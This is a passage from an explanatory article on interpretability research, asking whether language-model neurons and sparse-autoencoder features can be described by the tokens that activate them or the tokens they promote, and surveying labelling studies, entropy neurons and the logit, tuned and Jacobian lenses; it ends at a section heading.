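# Features inside language models that match neither input tokens nor output tokens

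## What it means to describe a neuron or feature by tokens

A language model is a neural network that reads text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside the network represent. They often pick out one internal unit and describe it by the words that make it active, or by the words that become more likely when it is active. This works well for many units, but less well for a unit that represents something the text never mentions, such as the middle step of a two-step question, or one that tracks a quantity with no word of its own. Researchers disagree about how common such units are and how much they matter.

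### The parts of the model

Language models take in and produce *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers (1,600 in the largest version of GPT-2).

From then on the model keeps one vector at each token position. Researchers call this vector the *residual stream*, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

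x_mid = x + (the sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention moves information between positions, which is how the vector at the last word of a prompt gets information about the earlier words. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called the feed-forward layer, processes each position separately. After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector by an *output matrix* to get one score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities.

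The vector at a given position starts out representing one token and ends up as a prediction of the next, so it can be interpreted in terms of tokens at both ends of the model. In between, a direction in the vector need not correspond to any token, although the blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020) points out that adding each layer's output to the vector makes it easy for all layers to share one coordinate system.

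A *neuron* is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. Each neuron i has a vector kᵢ for reading and a vector vᵢ for writing, and the layer's output is a sum over neurons (leaving out constant terms):

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The dot product x · kᵢ measures how far the residual stream points along kᵢ. The function f sets negative values to zero or close to it. The result, the neuron's *activation*, determines how much of vᵢ the layer adds to the stream. Many newer models also have weights that gate each neuron, and *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) argues that working out what such a neuron does requires taking the gate into account.

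Single neurons are often hard to describe because the texts that activate one neuron may be unrelated. The usual explanation, which the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) repeats, is *superposition*, in which the model represents a very large number of concepts by giving each one a combination of neurons, so any one neuron takes part in several concepts. This tendency has limits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the learned features that researchers devised to replace them.

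### Dictionary features and attribution graphs

The best-known replacement comes from a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. In the standard form, which *Llama Scope* (2024) sets out, an encoder computes a long list of activations, f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the original vector as W_dec f(x) + b_dec. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total size of the activations. The second penalty pushes most activations to zero, so the autoencoder has to rebuild each vector from a few entries. Each entry is a *dictionary feature*, and like a neuron it has a reading side (in the encoder) and a writing side (in the decoder). Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* describes splitting a layer of 512 neurons in a small model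 into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, but training rewards only accurate rebuilding and sparsity, so someone has to check this afterwards.

A *transcoder* has the same architecture as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output vector from the layer's input vector, so its features approximate the layer's computation. In a blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues examined the texts that most activated each of 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model. They saw a clear pattern in the texts for 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. They counted a feature as interpretable if its texts showed such a pattern, so a feature could pass without anyone knowing how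 it affects the model's output.

An *attribution graph* records which features contributed to which others on a given prompt. Once transcoders stand in for the MLP layers, the arithmetic is short. An earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one at the same position is

(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

Only the activation depends on the prompt, because the dot product is fixed after training. A similar formula handles contributions that pass through attention from other positions, taking the attention scores as given. To build the graph, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one feature, find the earlier features that contribute most to it, keep the top few, repeat the search for each of those, and merge the remaining paths. The graph describes the transcoders, so its accuracy depends on how closely they imitate the real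 layers. It can also describe a feature in the middle of the model by its neighbours in the graph, without using tokens.

### Input descriptions and output descriptions

An *input description* characterizes a unit by the tokens or contexts that activate it. For example, Dunefsky and colleagues scored every token in the vocabulary by how strongly its embedding would activate a certain transcoder feature in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2. The top-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". These are fragments of European surnames, most of them Polish, so "activates on Polish surnames" is a fair input description. For deeper layers, researchers more often run a large body of text through the network and look for what the most strongly activating passages have in common.

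An *output description* describes a unit by the tokens whose probability it raises or lowers. The quickest way to get one is to multiply the unit's writing vector by the output matrix, which again gives every token a score. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) reports a neuron whose top-scoring tokens include "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". This neuron could reasonably be described as promoting words for food and drink.

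That multiplication measures only the unit's direct effect on the output and leaves out its effects through later layers. The alternative is to change the unit's activation, run the rest of the model, and see which tokens become more likely. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a second language model to write a short summary of those tokens. In one worked example in the second model's instructions, a neuron that makes "4", "10" and "one" more likely on different prompts gets the label "numbers".

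The two descriptions of a unit can differ. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that activates on words about cats and promotes "cute" and "lovely" when researchers amplify it. Calling it a cat feature or a cute feature describes only half of what it does. Liu, Li and colleagues propose adding a statement of how the activating texts relate to the promoted tokens, though this statement is still based on those texts and tokens.

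### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Much of this way of reading neurons comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which proposed that an MLP layer works like a lookup table. The reading vector kᵢ is a *key* that matches some pattern in the text so far, and the writing vector vᵢ is a *value* that holds a distribution over the tokens likely to follow that pattern.

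"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined the keys of ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each of these 160 keys, graduate students read the 25 training passages with the highest activation and looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of them. They found at least one pattern for every key, which is good evidence that the texts activating a neuron are rarely random. A key in layer 1 matched passages ending in "substitutes", while a key in layer 16 matched passages about television shows that had no obvious wording in common. The students found 3.6 patterns per key on average, so many of these input descriptions are lists, roughly as superposition would lead us to expect.

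The evidence for the values was weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a distribution over the vocabulary and checked whether its top token was the word that came next in the passage that most activated the key. This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10, but the rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers. Random guessing would give 0.0004%, so the link between keys and values is real, and matching the exact word from a single passage is a strict test. Still, the lookup-table picture has direct support only in the upper part of this model. Geva and colleagues suggest that the lower layers may use a different coordinate system, in which case the output matrix is the wrong tool for reading them.

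The 2022 paper dropped the requirement that values predict the next word and asked whether they promote recognisable concepts. Suppose a neuron with activation m adds m·v to the residual stream. Before the softmax rescales everything to sum to one, this multiplies the probability of token w by

exp(m · (e_w · v))

where e_w is the row of the output matrix for w. The input affects only m. The score e_w · v belongs to the neuron itself, and it ranks the whole vocabulary.

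Any vector, even a random one, produces such a ranking, so a ranking is informative only if its top tokens make sense. Annotators looked at the top 30 tokens for each of 120 neurons in GPT-2 and 160 in the Wikipedia model, and counted a concept when at least four tokens shared it. In GPT-2, 37% of the top tokens belonged to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. Geva and colleagues think these numbers are too low, because annotators had to spot patterns among tokens without context. These are percentages of tokens, so they don't measure the share of neurons with a usable output description.

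### How strong a claim is the endpoint view?

The *endpoint view* is that input and output descriptions are enough to explain most units of a model. In a stronger version, every unit can be described by tokens, and in a weaker one, token descriptions are only a good first account.

A single well-studied unit with no token description refutes the strong version. Only a count can refute the "most units" version, because it allows for individual exceptions. It is less clear what would refute the weak version, but it would be in doubt if token descriptions regularly misled people, or if the units they miss, however few, did a large share of the important computation.

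The claims in these sources are easy to overstate. The 2020 paper says that *each* key correlates with input patterns a human can recognise, but it bases this on 160 neurons, and it limits its claim about outputs to upper layers. The 2022 paper says that the promoted concepts are "often" interpretable. *interpreting GPT* goes further in one respect. It proposes that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space", meaning that the network converts inputs into guesses about the output almost immediately and then refines the guesses. The post labels this as speculation and warns that its method, the *logit lens*, which applies the output matrix to intermediate vectors, shows only part of what is there.

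Other papers leave more room for features tied to neither input nor output tokens. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) relays a comparison with neuroscience in which early neurons resemble sensory neurons, late ones resemble motor neurons, and those in between respond to higher-level concepts. Liu and colleagues deny that either inputs or outputs fully characterise a feature. None of these papers defends the strong version for both inputs and outputs at once, but anyone who labels every feature in a model with one line about tokens is assuming it in practice.

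### Four cases on one prompt

Part of the disagreement comes from conflating different cases. Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a prompt that helps to separate them: "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The correct continuation is "8". The natural way to reach this answer is to identify the animal as a spider and then recall how many legs spiders have, but "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

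| Case | Example on this prompt | Token that names it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit described by its input | Activates on "webs" | In the prompt |
| Unit described by its output | Raises the score of "8" | The next output |
| Nameable intermediate | Stands for "spider" | In the vocabulary, but neither in the prompt nor the next output |
| Feature without a one-token name | Carries out "find the leg count of this animal" | None |

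All the examples except "spider" are hypothetical units that illustrate the contrast. "Spider" is a *nameable intermediate*, and researchers also call it a *bridge entity* because it links two facts. To test whether a particular model uses "spider" as an intermediate step, researchers apply readouts such as the logit lens and the newer Jacobian lens, and they swap "spider" for another animal inside the model.

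"Nameable intermediate" describes what a feature does on a particular prompt, and the same feature can fall under another case elsewhere. The spider feature has an ordinary input description in a sentence that contains the word "spider", and an ordinary output description just before the model writes "spider". Across a large body of text, its strongest activations would probably fall on passages that mention spiders, so it would be classed as one more unit that tokens describe well. A defender of the endpoint view could fairly count it as a success. A critic could fairly reply that the label "activates on mentions of spiders" leaves out what the feature does in the question about legs, which doesn't mention spiders. The defender is describing what the feature responds to in general, and the critic is describing what it does partway through a particular computation.

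Whether a feature has a one-token name depends partly on the vocabulary. The Golden Gate Bridge has a name that takes several tokens, and *Verbalizable Representations* lists this as a limitation of the Jacobian lens, which in its basic form covers only single-token concepts. A larger vocabulary would fix that, but it would not obviously help with an operation like looking up a leg count, or with a running tally of the characters in a line of text. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the same research, notes that a sparse autoencoder can discover features with no convenient one-token name because its dictionary does not start from the vocabulary. A readout that returns vocabulary tokens could show "spider" and miss the leg-count lookup, so the lack of unnamed features in such a readout is weak evidence that the model has none.

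## Surveys of neurons and features: how many have an input or output description

Researchers estimate how many units have a token description by labeling units in bulk, usually with a second language model, and scoring the labels. The share of units with a good description depends heavily on what counts as good, and published figures range from under 1% to about 90%.

### OpenAI's labels for every neuron in GPT-2

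In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes the procedure. GPT-4 read the five text excerpts that most activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on five to ten new excerpts. The explanation's score measured how closely the predictions matched the real activations.

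Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI takes this score to mean that the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly.

The 99.7% of GPT-2's neurons that scored below 0.8 may still have input descriptions, because that cutoff is strict and GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than humans did. Scores rose when OpenAI used a more capable model to write the explanations, or asked GPT-4 to revise them in light of counterexamples, so explanations from today's models would probably score higher. But the method worked poorly on larger models, which OpenAI thinks may be because later layers are harder to explain.

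The survey also described only what activates each neuron, not what the neuron does to the output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might add one to a running count of sentences. The label "activates on full stops" would be accurate in both cases.

### What human readers found

Using human readers avoids relying on a weak labelling model, but their results vary widely too. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 neurons, 50 SAE features and 50 transcoder features from one middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. One annotator read the ten texts that most activated each unit, without knowing which kind of unit it was. The annotator saw no clear pattern for 36 of the neurons, 35 of the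 SAE features and 23 of the transcoder features. Of the 14 neurons with a pattern, six responded to surface details such as a particular word or punctuation mark, and eight responded to a broader concept.

Readers found a clear pattern in 30% of the SAE features, compared with 76% in a similar test by Dunefsky and colleagues on Pythia-410M. Even with samples of only 50, chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. The two studies used different models, layers and readers, and the readers in one study may have accepted looser resemblances as patterns.

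### Descriptions from the output side

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested labels on both the input and output sides in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. They sampled more than 10,000 units from four models and described them with three methods. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions for all three methods, using different evidence for each.

The standard method gives GPT-4o mini the texts that most activate the unit. *Vocabulary projection* applies the output matrix to the unit's writing vector and supplies the 50 highest- and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. *Token change* fixes the unit's activation at a high value and supplies the tokens whose logits change most across 32 random passages. Both output methods take little compute because they need at most two runs of the model on a little text, while the standard method must search a large corpus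 for activating passages.

For the input test, another model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues had the model continue open-ended prompts such as "I think that" while they held the unit's activation at various fixed values. They did the same for two random units. Gemini then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so random guessing would succeed a third of the time.

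The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, followed by the percentage that passed the output test. For the last two columns, Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three methods, either by giving GPT-4o mini all the raw evidence at once or by joining the three finished descriptions.

| Units | Activating texts | Vocabulary projection | Token change | Combined evidence | Joined descriptions |
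|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, residual stream features | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.1 / 56.5 | 44.7 / 54.9 | 66.6 / 64.9 | 57.7 / 66.9 |
| Gemma-2 2B, MLP features | 50.4 / 35.1 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 31.6 / 49.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, residual stream features | 30.3 / 71.8 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 28.5 / 75.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, MLP neurons | 85.6 / 36.9 | 71.2 / 45.8 | 74.0 / 43.8 | 86.2 / 41.8 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

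Activating texts beat both output methods on the input test in every row. The output methods usually did better on the output test, although on the Llama features activating texts did about as well as token change and better than vocabulary projection. Combining the methods generally gave the best results on both tests, except in the last row, where vocabulary projection alone did best on outputs and a more elaborate way of choosing a label from activating texts reached 89.8% on inputs.

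The pass rates may include lucky guesses, so they need adjusting before they can be read as shares of describable units. If the judge recognised a fraction p of the units and guessed on the rest, with a one-in-three chance of being right, the pass rate would be p + (1 − p)/3. On that assumption, the judge recognised about 50% of Gemma's residual stream features, which had a pass rate of 66.9%, and about 19% of the Llama neurons, which had a pass rate of 45.8%.

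The input test favours neurons. A gated neuron has a nonzero activation on almost every token, so even a useless description would pass about half the time. A dictionary feature is zero on most text, and a tie at zero counts as a failure. This probably explains part of the gap between 86% for the neurons and 36% for the Llama features.

Combining the input and output methods helps because they often give different information about a feature. For example, one feature activates on passages about bidding and business competition, and promotes the word "war". Together, these suggest that it promotes "war" in phrases like "bidding war" and "trade war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input description with the vocabulary projection for 100 Gemma features, using descriptions that had passed both tests. The two were similar for 41% of the features. For 23% they described different aspects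 that made sense together, and for another 23% the output description was a more general version of the input one. The remaining 13% had no clear relation.

### Features that never seem to activate

Some dictionary features, called *dead* features, never activate on any text in the corpus that researchers search, so an input survey can't label them. They make up as many as 29% of the features in some Gemma autoencoders.

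Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features and used their output descriptions to look for text that activates them. Gemini wrote 150 sentences per feature, and the researchers built 1,450 short sequences from the tokens the output methods had identified. Of the residual stream features, 62% activated on at least one of these prompts, but only 9.1% of the MLP features did.

This shows that a feature can lack an input label only because the corpus didn't include the right text. But most of the successes came from very artificial prompts. In 73% of them, the prompt was just a start-of-text marker and one token, and only 12% came from a sentence that Gemini wrote. Activating on an isolated token isn't strong evidence that a feature does anything useful in ordinary text.

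A more important limitation here is that the output methods describe a feature with tokens from the vocabulary. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say these methods may not describe features well when words don't naturally express them, such as features that track position in the text. A feature without a one-token name could therefore be counted as a failure, along with features that mean nothing.

### Failures that come from the readout

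Vocabulary projection applies the logit lens to a feature's writing vector. Researchers often rely on it heavily. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), for example, treats the top 20 tokens as a faithful explanation of a feature's role. In *Query Lens* (2026), Lee, Bang and colleagues object that the method gives seemingly unrelated tokens for many features, especially in early layers. They argue that this is partly because it leaves out the feature's effects through later layers.

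Their alternative includes these indirect effects. Let W be the output matrix and v the writing vector of a feature in layer l. The two methods score the vocabulary as follows:

logit lens: W v

Query Lens: W (I + J_L) ⋯ (I + J_{l+1}) v

J_k is the *Jacobian* of layer k, a matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in the layer's input changes what the layer adds to the residual stream. (Strictly, each layer has one such factor for attention and one for the MLP.) The identity matrix I represents the part of the vector that bypasses the layer unchanged. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every route from the feature to the output, and the logit lens keeps only the route that bypasses all the later layers. Query Lens also works in the other direction, carrying the feature's reading vector back to the embeddings to find which token, if substituted into the prompt, would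 most increase the feature's activation.

Lee and colleagues tested Query Lens on 2,400 features from four small models. To score the output side, they amplified each feature on 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that" and noted the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking. They checked how many of these appeared in each method's list of 25. Query Lens raised the average overlap from 12.6% to 15.2% in GPT-2 Small, and from 6.1% to 10.6% in Gemma-3-270M. The input side improved much more. In GPT-2 Small, the 25 tokens listed by Query Lens covered 39.3% of the tokens that most activated the feature in real sentences, compared with 7.8% for the logit lens applied to the reading vector.

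For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the logit lens lists "resil", "soDeliveryDate", "SCP" and "Haram" among the top tokens, while Query Lens lists "forestry", "deforestation", "WWF" and "forest". A survey that used the logit lens would have counted this feature as having no output description, although it has a fairly clear one.

Lee and colleagues asked GPT-5-nano to rate from 0 to 10 how well each token list fitted a single theme. The average for output lists rose from 4.9 to 6.0 in GPT-2 Small and from 5.1 to 7.0 in Qwen-3-1.7B. They don't count how many features change from unclear to clear in this way, and many lists could still be mixed at these averages. The output overlap is also low in absolute terms, although picking the right 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 or more is a hard test. Amplifying the feature and recording what changes, as in token change, does nearly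 as well when researchers choose the strength carefully, and on Qwen the difference is within the margin of error.

Lee and colleagues also found signs that different layers respond to different parts of the same writing vector. They fitted linear maps from 1,000 features in each layer of GPT-2 Small to the responses of each later layer. Maps into the same layer were much more alike than maps into different layers. If this holds generally, an output description combines several effects, and a feature could affect layer 5 in one way and layer 10 in another without either effect appearing clearly in the final list of tokens.

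### Enrichment and depletion neurons

A survey can also classify neurons from their weights alone, without any labels. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* does this for every MLP neuron in 12 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. A gated neuron has two reading vectors, w_gate and w_in, and its activation on a residual stream vector x is

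Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where Swish is close to zero for negative inputs. The neuron's writing vector is w_out.

The survey measures the angles between the three vectors. If w_out points roughly the same way as w_in (cosine above 0.5), the neuron is an *enrichment* neuron, which strengthens a direction already in the stream. If w_out points roughly the opposite way (cosine below −0.5), it is a *depletion* neuron, which weakens that direction. The paper adds the word "conditional" when w_gate points somewhere else, because the neuron then acts only if another condition also holds.

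In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons write along a direction they also read, and the share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. The pattern is broadly the same in all 12 models, with enrichment dominant in the early-middle layers and a shift towards depletion at the end. The paper suggests that the early-middle neurons add related facts to a concept (such as Dublin to Ireland) and that the late ones remove information that isn't needed to predict the next token. It leaves testing this to later work.

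This approach classifies every neuron, while an earlier scheme based on what neurons do classified only 1–5% of them, according to the same paper. But readers can't tell from a class such as "enrichment" which concept a neuron strengthens, or whether any token names that concept. A middle-layer neuron that strengthens an unstated bridge entity would be in the same class as one that repeats a word from the prompt. The paper gives token readings for six neurons, including an enrichment neuron that promotes "review" when the residual stream already points towards "review". All six come from the last few layers of OLMo-7B, and the researchers chose them because their output tokens were easy to read.

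The other 75% of neurons in the Llama model write in a direction that differs from both reading vectors. Each of these neurons may still need only one description, because the angle between two vectors doesn't reliably measure how much their meanings differ. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet both have a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). The paper finds many neurons whose two reading vectors are nearly perpendicular but still appear to detect the same concept.

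### Neurons that respond to the surrounding text

Some neurons have a good input description that a list of activating tokens would miss. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, looks for them in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Six attention heads in that layer spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on what each token is, so together they produce something close to a weighted average of the preceding text. Gibson approximates their effect on neuron j as a sum over the earlier tokens:

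Σᵢ (weight of position i) × (contribution of token xᵢ to neuron j)

The contributions come from the model's weights and some constants that Gibson measures on one sample text. This lets one rank the whole vocabulary by how much each token, anywhere in the recent text, pushes a given neuron up or down.

Tokens that raise neuron 704's activation include "British", "favour", "Labour", "centre" and "colour", while those that lower it include "favor", "color", "center", "mom" and "Texas". The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth English from American English. Gibson calculated these contributions with "the" as the current token, so the neuron can respond strongly at a word that doesn't indicate either variety. A labeller that looked only at the token where the neuron was active would see "the", but one that read whole passages could find the right description.

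A single-token label therefore doesn't describe neuron 704 well, but the endpoint view can still account for it because that view allows descriptions by context. It is also hard to say how common such neurons are. Gibson set the threshold to select at least 100 neurons, so the number selected isn't an estimate of how many there are.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

*Entropy neurons*, which are in the last layer, are a harder case because they have a large effect on the output without promoting any particular token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how they work.

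Before the output matrix produces the logits, the model applies *LayerNorm*, which divides the residual stream vector by a measure of its size. Stolfo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small's output matrix gives almost no weight to about a dozen of the vector's 768 dimensions. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these dimensions, so they barely affect any logit directly. But their output makes the vector larger, so LayerNorm divides it by a larger number and all the logits move closer together.

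For example, suppose two tokens have logits of 4 and 2. The first is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the second. If the neuron halves both logits, the ratio falls to e¹ ≈ 2.7. The ranking of tokens stays the same, but the model is less confident.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this by replacing a neuron's activation with its average over a dataset and measuring the change in the model's prediction error. They then repeated the measurement while holding LayerNorm's divisor fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made a large difference for six entropy neurons, in some cases removing most of the change in error. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

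They also describe *token frequency neurons*, which raise or lower every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. These neurons have an output description in ordinary language ("makes common tokens more likely"), but a list of top tokens would express it poorly.

Entropy neurons are a counterexample to the claim that every unit has an output description in terms of tokens, but some may still have input descriptions. Stolfo and colleagues found that entropy neurons lower the model's confidence when it is continuing a repeated passage, so "responds to repeated text" may be a reasonable partial label for some of them. Entropy neurons adjust the final prediction rather than representing abstract concepts midway through a chain of reasoning.

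### Why a failed label is hard to interpret

A survey may fail to label a unit because the unit represents something abstract that words don't capture well. The unit may also combine several ordinary concepts. In an image-recognition network, Oikarinen and Weng found a neuron that responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. Both parts are easy to describe separately, but no single short label covers them. The labelling method may also be too weak, as it was for the forest feature.

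A dictionary feature may itself be an artefact. Ye and colleagues compared 16,384 transcoder features with the neurons of the MLP layer that the transcoder imitates. For 66% of the features, no neuron had even a loosely similar writing vector. The transcoder may have separated concepts that the neurons mix together, or it may have produced features that the model doesn't use. Ye and colleagues say they can't determine which from their analysis. If the model doesn't use a feature, failing to label that feature is not evidence about the model.

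A label can also predict a unit's activity without showing that the model has learned anything. Ye and colleagues had a language model summarise what activates a unit and then predict whether the unit would be active on new text. SAE features scored 0.78 on average and ordinary neurons 0.71, but neurons in an untrained, randomly initialised version of the model being studied scored 0.68. Most of the score therefore reflects regularities that exist without learning, and only the margin above 0.68 is evidence of what the model has learned.

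Labels based on the strongest activations may also describe very little of what a unit does. Oikarinen and Weng switched off the neurons of the image network one at a time and measured the effect on each test image. The 15 images that most activated a neuron accounted for 0.26% of its total effect on average, and the top 10% of images accounted for 31%. Language models may differ, but most of the input labels in these surveys also come from a few top examples.

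### Do the surveys support "most"?

The surveys give some support to a narrower claim than the endpoint view, one about inputs alone. Almost 90% of the Llama neurons had a label that passed the input test, but the test was lenient. Much smaller shares of the Llama dictionary features had labels that passed the same test, and Ye and colleagues' annotator found no pattern in most neurons and SAE features.

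If a good description has to pass both the input and output tests, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found one for at most half of the units in three of their four groups. The share of units that pass both tests can't exceed the lower of the two pass rates. Using the best method for each test, that limit is 50% for Gemma's MLP features, 46% for the Llama neurons and 37% for the Llama features, without subtracting descriptions that passed by chance. Only among Gemma's residual stream features could a majority pass both tests.

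These figures don't refute the endpoint view either. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call their output test fairly noisy, and they suggest that MLP features score badly because each MLP layer changes the residual stream only a little, which makes its features hard to amplify. Better labellers and tests could raise all of these numbers. But higher numbers wouldn't confirm the endpoint view, because a survey gives every unit equal weight. If the few units that a model needs to answer a two-step question all failed, the percentage would hardly change.

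## Reading unspoken words out of the middle layers

Surveys label a model's units one at a time. Researchers can also convert the whole residual stream vector at one position, partway through the model, into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. If a word near the top of the list is not in the prompt and is not the model's next output, the model may be using it as an intermediate step. Researchers call the methods for making these lists *lenses*, and the three main ones can give quite different words for the same vector.

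### The logit lens

The logit lens treats a vector from the middle of the model as if it were the final one. If h_ℓ is the residual stream vector after layer ℓ and W is the output matrix, then

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(h_ℓ))

where norm is the model's final LayerNorm or a similar rescaling.

*interpreting GPT* tried this on GPT-2 with a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After the words "model with 175", the top token in the middle layers was "million", although the model finally predicted a comma and the real text continued with "billion". Early layers usually gave nonsense or a word of roughly the right type, and later layers gave better guesses. According to the post, the layers might keep using the same coordinates because the residual stream is additive and because training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

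An addendum to the post complicates its idea that the model converts input into guesses about the output almost immediately. Input tokens often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, out of 50,257 tokens, well into the network. The model preserved the word "plasma" especially well in a passage that later repeated it. So even in GPT-2, the middle layers seem to hold traces of the input as well as guesses.

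The logit lens is much less reliable on some other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it works reasonably well for GPT-2 but gives nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. They attribute part of the problem to drift, where the same feature can point in different directions at different layers.

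### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues correct for drift by learning a translation for each layer:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

The matrix A_ℓ and the constant vector b_ℓ convert layer ℓ's coordinates into those of the final layer. Training adjusts them to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. Belrose and colleagues found that this lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens did on models with up to 20 billion parameters.

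The tuned lens is good for finding what the model would predict if it stopped at layer ℓ, but its training objective makes it worse at finding intermediate steps. Suppose a vector represents "spider" and also contains signs that the question is about a number of legs. The model's final output is "8", so training penalises the lens for showing "spider" and rewards it for showing "8" as soon as it can predict that answer. It can do so early because A_ℓ and b_ℓ can use any correlation between the current vector and the final output.

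### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic introduced the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures which words the model would become more likely to write, now or later, if the vector changed slightly.

Anthropic's researchers run a prompt through the model and take the vector at layer ℓ and position t. They calculate how a small change to this vector would change the final vector at position t and at every later position t′. The result for each pair of positions is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t. They then average over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

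J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all prompts, all t, and all t′ ≥ t

This gives one square matrix per layer, which they compute once and can then use on any prompt. To read a vector, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the output matrix as usual:

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, the formula would be the logit lens. Each row of W J_ℓ is a *J-lens vector*, the direction at layer ℓ that corresponds to one vocabulary token. The formula replaces all the later layers with a single linear map, which is accurate for small changes but only approximate for a whole vector.

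Averaging the Jacobian over many contexts shows what a direction generally makes the model say, rather than its effect on one prompt. On the question about the animal that spins webs, strengthening the "spider" direction should make "8" more likely, so a Jacobian from that prompt alone might label the direction "8". Suppose the direction raises the logit of "8" by 3 on this prompt and by nothing on 999 others, and raises the logit of "spider" by 0.1 on all 1,000. The average increase is 0.003 for "8" and 0.1 for "spider", so the direction is correctly labeled "spider".

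Future tokens matter because a model often works something out well before it is needed in the output. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's request, illustrates this with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Models tend to retrieve facts about Jordan, including basketball and Chicago, at the word "Jordan", before the word "sport" appears. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word at that point, so a lens based only on the next token would tend to miss it.

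Anthropic tested alternative versions of the J-lens, and those limited to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens. The reviewer reads these tests as evidence that most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from future tokens. But Anthropic says the versions perform fairly similarly, so it isn't clear how large the effect of future tokens is.

### Which lens finds the middle step?

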